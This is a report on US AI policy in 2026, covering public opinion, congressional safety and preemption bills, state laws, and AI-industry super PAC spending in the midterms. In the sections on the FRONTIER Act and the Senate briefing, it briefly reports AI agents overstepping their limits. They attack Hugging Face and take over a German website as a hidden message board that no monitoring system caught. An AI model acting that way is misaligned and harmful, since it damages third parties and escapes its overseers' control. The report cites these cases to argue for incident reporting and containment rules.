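Voters can also call an issue a major factor and still vote as usual. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but this does not show that the issue changed anyone's vote, because Democrats were already more hostile to data centres. In 41 local ballot contests, voters could decide on data centres without abandoning their party, and they took the side opposed to development in all but one.

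The 1% figures may still understate AI's influence somewhat. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill would probably tell a pollster that the biggest issue is the cost of living, and someone who can't find a first office job would probably say the economy. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek panel that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". He said they felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. Candidates can appeal to that feeling, but they can't infer from it whether to promise an agency, a public fund or a ban.

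Although 79% of Republicans support a federal AI agency, a Republican in Congress could probably vote against one without much risk of losing the next election. The risk would grow if an opponent could connect the vote to electricity bills or jobs.

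## How far support has become law

Most voters in both parties want the government to test powerful AI models, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring it. In mid-September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of bills in Congress that would regulate the industry or help it grow. States passed several laws in the meantime, and much of the argument in Congress is about whether to override them.

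### The June framework

The most comprehensive safety proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to get comments before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California, joined them.

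Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft's main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each developer would have to publish a framework for judging whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it responds to serious incidents, and the risks of models that only its own staff use. This last requirement could help prevent accidents like the break-ins of 2026.

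Under a federal AI bill, auditors would examine the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A company that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day. Even that maximum, about $30 million a month, might not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use or deploy them. A guide from Trahan's office named some of the state laws the draft would preempt, including California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI content. The guide said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Congress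 would set national standards in their place, and state attorneys general could enforce them. Roll Call noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

Under the draft, California companies would notice little difference at first, because the state's frontier law, SB 53, already has the same $500 million revenue threshold and uses the same two numbers to define catastrophic risk. But California could not strengthen its rules on development for three years. That is a long time in this industry, given that ChatGPT was about six months old three years before the draft came out.

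The line between development and deployment is also hard to draw. Suppose a state forbids companies to sell a model until they have tested it for dangerous abilities. The state could say the law concerns deployment because it applies to the sale. A company could answer that the law concerns development, because it has to run the tests and fix the problems while building the model. Courts would have to decide, and they might not do so before the three years are over.

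Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. His group had already launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Unions and consumer groups objected too, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

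On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill based on the draft, with Trahan and Franklin among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill keeps the audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and requires more of bigger developers. The bill also keeps the three-year preemption. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries later cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI, which suggests that the early rejection did not settle the party's view.

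After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models during tests to the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late August he was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had got through House committees since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. That week the House passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need, a subject on which members hear far more from voters.

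The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. Like all unfinished bills, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Bills that would test models or shut them down

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a stricter bill than the FRONTIER Act. It would require the Energy Department, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. As introduced, the bill would bar a developer that did not take part from deploying its model and fine it at least $1 million for each day it broke the rule.

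The bill would also have the department draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The same phrase later appeared in Marsha Blackburn's draft. The bill would not authorise the government to take over anything, since Congress would have to pass another law first. That explains how Hawley could sponsor it and still oppose public ownership. In September 2026 he said that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it".

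A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch". It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Ro Khanna published a five-step plan that includes certifying new models and creating a federal agency for AI.

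Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who promotes an AI Accountability Agenda, has focused more on how AI affects people than on frontier models. His AI Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, would require independent checks for discrimination in software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Form of control | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published safety plans, audits, incident reports | Introduced in July 2026 |
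| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory government testing | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Senate safety draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Kill-switch bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Power to shut models down | Short of support in September 2026 |
| AI wealth fund | Sanders (independent) | Half ownership | Sent to committee in June 2026 |
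| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (D) | Ban, pause and licensing | Unveiled in September 2026 |

Four of these six proposals, including two of the stricter ones, have sponsors from both parties. Sponsors have found partners in the other party fairly easily but have had more trouble with their own party's leaders.

### Groups within each party

Sanders is nearly alone among congressional Democrats and their allies in proposing that the public own half the industry. Other progressives would rather tax it. Axios reported in May that Elizabeth Warren had proposed taxing AI companies and data centres, and that Greg Casar had his own AI tax plan. Khanna, Lieu and Blumenthal focus more on regulation. So does Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

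Trahan, Peters and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota are more willing to bargain with Republicans, and Trahan has accepted preemption as a concession. She says her framework would address the dangers of AI "without smothering American innovation". Democrats who mainly want growth are more common among governors competing for data centres, such as Gretchen Whitmer, than among members of Congress who write AI bills.

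Republicans disagree about how much to regulate AI companies and whether states should set their own rules. The populists, Hawley, Blackburn and Chip Roy, want limits on the companies. Obernolte and Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, want one set of national rules to replace the many state ones, and will accept some duties for companies in exchange. Speaker Mike Johnson shares the White House's position and would leave safety to the companies. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, stands between Cruz and Johnson. He rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax", but wants the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to turn some of them into law afterwards.

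A fight over preemption in July 2025 showed the Republican split. Cruz and others had put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Blackburn negotiated a softer version with Cruz that would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and people's likenesses, then abandoned the deal. She joined Cantwell, Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99–1, Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

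That vote makes the opposition look broader than it was. The night before, at least four Republicans were on record against the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). Four were enough to defeat it, since Republicans held 53 seats and no Democrat would support it, and most of the other Republicans probably saw no reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail. In November, Republicans were still looking for support for new preemption language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

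### The Senate talks and the briefing of 16 September

In 2026, Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating an AI bill that had not yet been published. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* called it the only viable option before 2027. Thune and Klobuchar had got an earlier AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the new draft would give companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

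At one point the three senators were nearly ready to introduce a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to a Punchbowl News report summarised by Newsquawk, a financial news service. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose the risks of their systems publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or impose injunctions. This objection seems inconsistent with the company's June proposal, which would let an agency stop a release. But the proposal also offered Congress ways to limit the agency, and the June export controls showed how abruptly officials can block a model. Anthropic may have wanted a power to block models with more protection against misuse, though it still helped delay a bill that contained such a power.

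Of the companies, OpenAI became the most enthusiastic supporter of the talks. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress on 9 September to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical because they feared the bill would let the industry police itself. Their complaint is surprising because the bill lets officials block models, but much would depend on who decides that a model is unsafe. Cruz described the bill more narrowly than Stan did, saying it dealt with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats.

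Sanders tried to persuade senators directly, holding a private, bipartisan briefing on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google to warn about AI; Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had an hour, and the programme included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. In 2023, by contrast, senators had invited technology executives to a series of forums and asked them which rules they could accept.

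Cotra's presence gave senators a chance to hear how outsiders learn about accidents. In another case, OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. The Next Web reports that no monitoring system caught them and that two outside researchers found the site by searching the internet. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had known for weeks without telling the public. This is a good argument for compulsory incident reports, which are in the FRONTIER Act and which people can support without believing in superintelligence.

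Tegmark left the briefing encouraged. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), he said that concern about AI was finally getting attention in Washington and called for an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. But on the morning of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had described the chance to act before the midterms as essentially gone.

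By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, the AI companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House.

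### Where the bills get stuck

A bill usually has to get through a committee first, and the chair decides what the committee votes on. Cruz had considered holding a markup of AI bills on 29 July, but he waited for a bipartisan agreement because he wanted only legislation with a real chance of passing. Cantwell, whose support would have helped him get one, was not part of the September negotiations. Blackburn's bill complicated matters further by combining AI rules with the children's online safety law she has long campaigned for. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* cites reports that Cruz first doubted this package could pass the Senate and later decided to back it.

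A bill that leaves committee still needs time on the floor, which party leaders control. The Senate returned from its summer break on 14 September, seven weeks before the election. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said the next day that he didn't see any AI bill ready for a vote, and pointed to other priorities. Several senators said AI regulation had barely come up at their party's policy lunch that day, three days after the heads of the biggest AI companies had called for a slowdown.

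Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the 53 Republicans needed at least seven votes from outside their party. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, which is why the 2025 moratorium was in one. Safety rules mostly don't qualify because budget bills have to be about taxes and spending. Sanders's plan to take shares as a tax might partly qualify, so public ownership could in theory need fewer Senate votes than safety testing, even though it is less popular.

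The president can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Anthropic's experience in June partly supports the second claim. The government's existing power also gives him a reason to resist legislation, because a law that set out when officials may block a model would restrict him as well as the companies.

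The quarrel over preemption makes all these steps harder. Many Republicans will accept federal duties for AI companies only if the states have to stop making their own rules. Many Democrats will accept such preemption only if the federal duties are strong. Negotiators lose Republicans and the White House if they strengthen the duties, and Democrats, unions and safety groups if they weaken them. A bill without preemption would avoid the quarrel, but companies would have little reason to support it, since they would have to obey a new federal law as well as the state ones.

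Trahan has tried to win over the critics by comparing her bill with the White House's current secret review. She told the Pro-Human Assembly that the bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", and that it should be only the beginning. Her argument is strongest for people who dislike the secret review. More than two dozen advocates from left and right have asked the administration to publish the review's framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

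### What the states have done

State legislatures have passed much more legislation. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more AI bills shortly before the midterms. According to LaCasse, SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from selling the audits the law covers. Together, the two laws begin to create the profession of outside evaluators that the federal proposals assume already exists.

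Both laws will take effect slowly, with deadlines in January 2028 and January 2029. Neither requires a kill switch, as the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have. The laws move California towards independent assessment but don't give officials a general power to stop a release.

States can act faster partly because one party often controls the legislature and the governor's office, and few have anything like the Senate's 60-vote rule. California's laws reach further than most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. But a state can't run classified tests, control exports or negotiate with China. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, companies would probably argue that it preempted SB 813 as well, and their case would depend on whether assessing a new model counts as regulating its development.

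### Europe's different route

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before it had seen most of the dangers Americans are now arguing about. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose a risk to society as a whole. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine companies and, in serious cases, order a model off the European market, so it has a form of public control without owning any shares. OpenAI has already used the reporting system for the German website incident. But Europe can control how American companies build their models only by threatening their access to its customers, and The Next Web notes that the EU is now debating how many of its rules to keep.

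### The new Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterms, starting in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the result could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. Cantwell is in line to take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Cruz, which would make a weak federal standard that broadly preempts state laws much less likely. A strong standard would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

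Oversight is easier than passing a law. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, want the House to set up a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena documents and witnesses, and LaCasse cites a Politico report that Jeffries is open to the idea. Democrats on committees that already deal with AI may resist giving up jurisdiction. In September, Hawley had already sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack for a planned Senate investigation. A committee with subpoena power could compel OpenAI to answer, and could ask the administration for the review framework it has kept secret since August.

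## Industry money and the 2026 midterm elections

While Congress argued over these bills, AI executives and investors tried to influence who would vote on the next ones. They worked mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of that spending cancelled out because one part of the industry wanted lighter regulation and another wanted more regulation.

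### The main committees

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks election filings, shows that the network's super PACs raised $80.8 million. Nearly all of it came from four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. In April the network claimed a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, can keep its donors secret, which may explain some of the difference.

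Leading the Future spends on Democratic races through its committee Think Big and on Republican ones through American Mission. In mid-October another of its committees, Building the Future, began running advertisements for candidates who favour data centres. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this breaks federal disclosure rules.

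The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, the critic of federal preemption, leads its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists a $20 million gift from Anthropic to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money, and an Anthropic engineer gave almost as much.

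Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. It is unclear whether that condition covers everything Anthropic gave. Even a restricted gift can help a campaign indirectly by paying for the nonprofit's other work, which leaves more of other donors' money for elections. The nonprofit supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that Public First's Democratic arm had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

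Meta concentrated on the states, which have passed most of the country's AI laws. It committed $65 million and used four super PACs, starting with races in Texas and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. A Meta vice president told Quartz that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened American innovation. But an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed two of the four committees as dormant, including one with $45 million.

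### Advertisements that leave out AI

Many of these groups' advertisements did not mention AI. Both networks also used bland committee names, such as American Mission and Defending Our Values, so a viewer could easily miss the connection to the industry. By April, AI super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). One of the candidates was Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer who used to work for Musk's super PAC.

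Leading the Future had a reason to avoid mentioning AI, since most voters want more regulation of it than the group does. Public First's position is popular, yet its committees also ran advertisements on other topics, probably because few voters rank AI among their main concerns. A candidate who wins with such advertisements can't claim that voters endorsed a policy on AI.

Some groups did campaign on the issue. In the Kansas Senate race, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement that praised AI and warned that politicians like Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Senator Roger Marshall, the Republican the group supported, lost his seat.

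### Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. He then ran for an open House seat in Manhattan and promised to push for AI regulation in Congress too. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) recalls learning in November 2025 that an AI super PAC had made him its main target.

By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First responded with $450,000 in support of him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the primary on 23 June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen brought the total on his side to around $18 million,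 according to City & State (2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores. In the first, Think Big, a committee funded by technology investors, claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The second, from his supporters, featured a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores". The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

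Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The $8 million spent against Bores doesn't by itself explain the result, because Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Counting Bloomberg's money, outside spending to keep Bores out was about equal to the $18 million spent to elect him.

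The result did little for Leading the Future anyway, because Lasher held much the same views as the opponent the network had defeated. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

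Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, thinks the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he said that Bores was polling in single figures before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. The attacks certainly made Bores famous, but Public First and Larsen were also spending heavily to support him, which would have raised his standing without any backlash. Bores lost by about four points, so the attacks could also have cost him the race. Nobody can tell from one election whether they helped him more than they hurt him.

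### A quieter autumn

After the primaries, both networks did less than they could have. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. On 26 October, Leading the Future had $34 million available and had spent $7.4 million on the general election. Carson had planned for Public First to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Public First's two party arms spent on 16 candidates, including those they opposed.

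Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The Senate race in South Carolina supports that explanation. Two Leading the Future committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) calls this the industry's largest bet on a competitive race in November. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

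The two networks again took opposite sides in Florida's 25th district, but here Public First, the Anthropic-allied group that wants stronger safeguards, supported the Republican. It spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer and another $740,000 against one of his Republican rivals. Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

The table shows how the two networks did in some of the closest House and Senate races.

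| Race | Network | Spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won |
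| Florida, 25th district | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Singer lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | $599,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, whichever network was involved. Democrats won both the House and the Senate, and their good year explains these results better than the super PACs do. Graham might have lost even if the AI industry had spent nothing. Republicans also lost Senate races in Ohio and Texas, where the big technology spenders were cryptocurrency companies.

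*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives opposition to data centres some of the credit for Democratic victories. That is plausible in South Carolina, where Andrews campaigned against data centres, but the effect of that opposition is hard to separate from everything else that hurt Republicans.

The Democratic victory matters more to Leading the Future than any single defeat. The network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, who will be in the minority, and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Newsweek scored members of Congress from one (AI sceptic) to five (AI booster), and on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

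Supporters of public control gained at least one prominent senator, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, whose plan would let the public choose a majority of directors at frontier companies. Alliance for a Better Future had spent just over $1 million on his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers. Ro Khanna, who wants a federal agency for AI, kept his House seat in California. Speaker Mike Johnson, who would leave safety to the companies, also kept his seat but will lose control of the House.

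Citation Needed's *Elections* shows that AI companies and executives gave about $97,000 directly to Khanna, $109,000 to Johnson and $104,000 to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley, so some of his donors may be constituents. But all three were in safe seats, and people who give to a powerful politician certain to win are more likely to be seeking access than trying to change the result.

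### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs often publish the share of their candidates who won. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost. Every candidate Public First supported had also won, except Bores.

A committee can inflate such figures by giving modest help to many candidates who will win anyway. In March, American Mission spent about $748,000 on Gober in Texas. He won more than half the vote and avoided a run-off. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* cites this as proof that his race was never close.

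Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, shows how misleading a win rate can be. After the election, it said it had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to the losing side.

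White's combined figures for cryptocurrency and AI can mislead in the other direction. By the morning after the election, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the spending on losers was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio Senate race. Without Ohio, the industries spent more on winners than on losers, though nearly half of the spending on winners was Fairshake's in Nebraska. The totals are therefore a very poor measure of how AI money did.

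Public First's results look much worse by dollars spent than by number of candidates. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* puts the Republican arm's spending at $7.9 million by 1 December, and the Democratic arm spent $18.5 million. Nearly two-thirds of the total went to Bores, Singer and Marques, who all lost. Public First still called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is reasonable as a comment on Leading the Future's results, but it doesn't address what Public First's own money achieved.

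Both methods handle the Bores race poorly because they would count it as Leading the Future's largest success and Public First's largest failure, even though the winner had promised to regulate AI.

### Spending as a warning

A super PAC can also influence legislators by frightening them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these committees are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". White made a similar point before the primary, observing in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

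Leading the Future's filings fit this theory. Essentially all the money it spent against candidates, $8.2 million, went against Bores. That was a lot to spend to change one vote in the House, but it may have been a cheap way to warn every state legislator thinking of writing a similar law, because the network needed to punish only one person for the rest to notice.

The election results could understate the industry's influence, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill for fear of a super PAC doesn't announce the reason. But most of the visible evidence suggests that politicians were not deterred. Lasher kept his positions after seeing what happened to Bores. California's legislature passed two more AI bills. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won on the same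 day that Bores lost.

These politicians spoke up, and those who kept quiet are much harder to find. But after South Carolina, candidates have a reason to fear the industry's support as well as its opposition. If opponents can use AI money against the recipient, the industry's threat to spend more becomes less frightening.

### Sanders's request

In September, Sanders asked AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who favour regulation. Altman had made no commitment on election spending when the two met in June, according to the spokesman quoted by Cappelletti and Kim. Altman could not have ended Leading the Future by himself, since the OpenAI money in it came from Brockman and his wife, but he could have asked them to stop or publicly criticised the network.

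In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He did not say this as a promise to stop spending, and it is unclear whether any of the companies has made one. According to Stan, Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the election.
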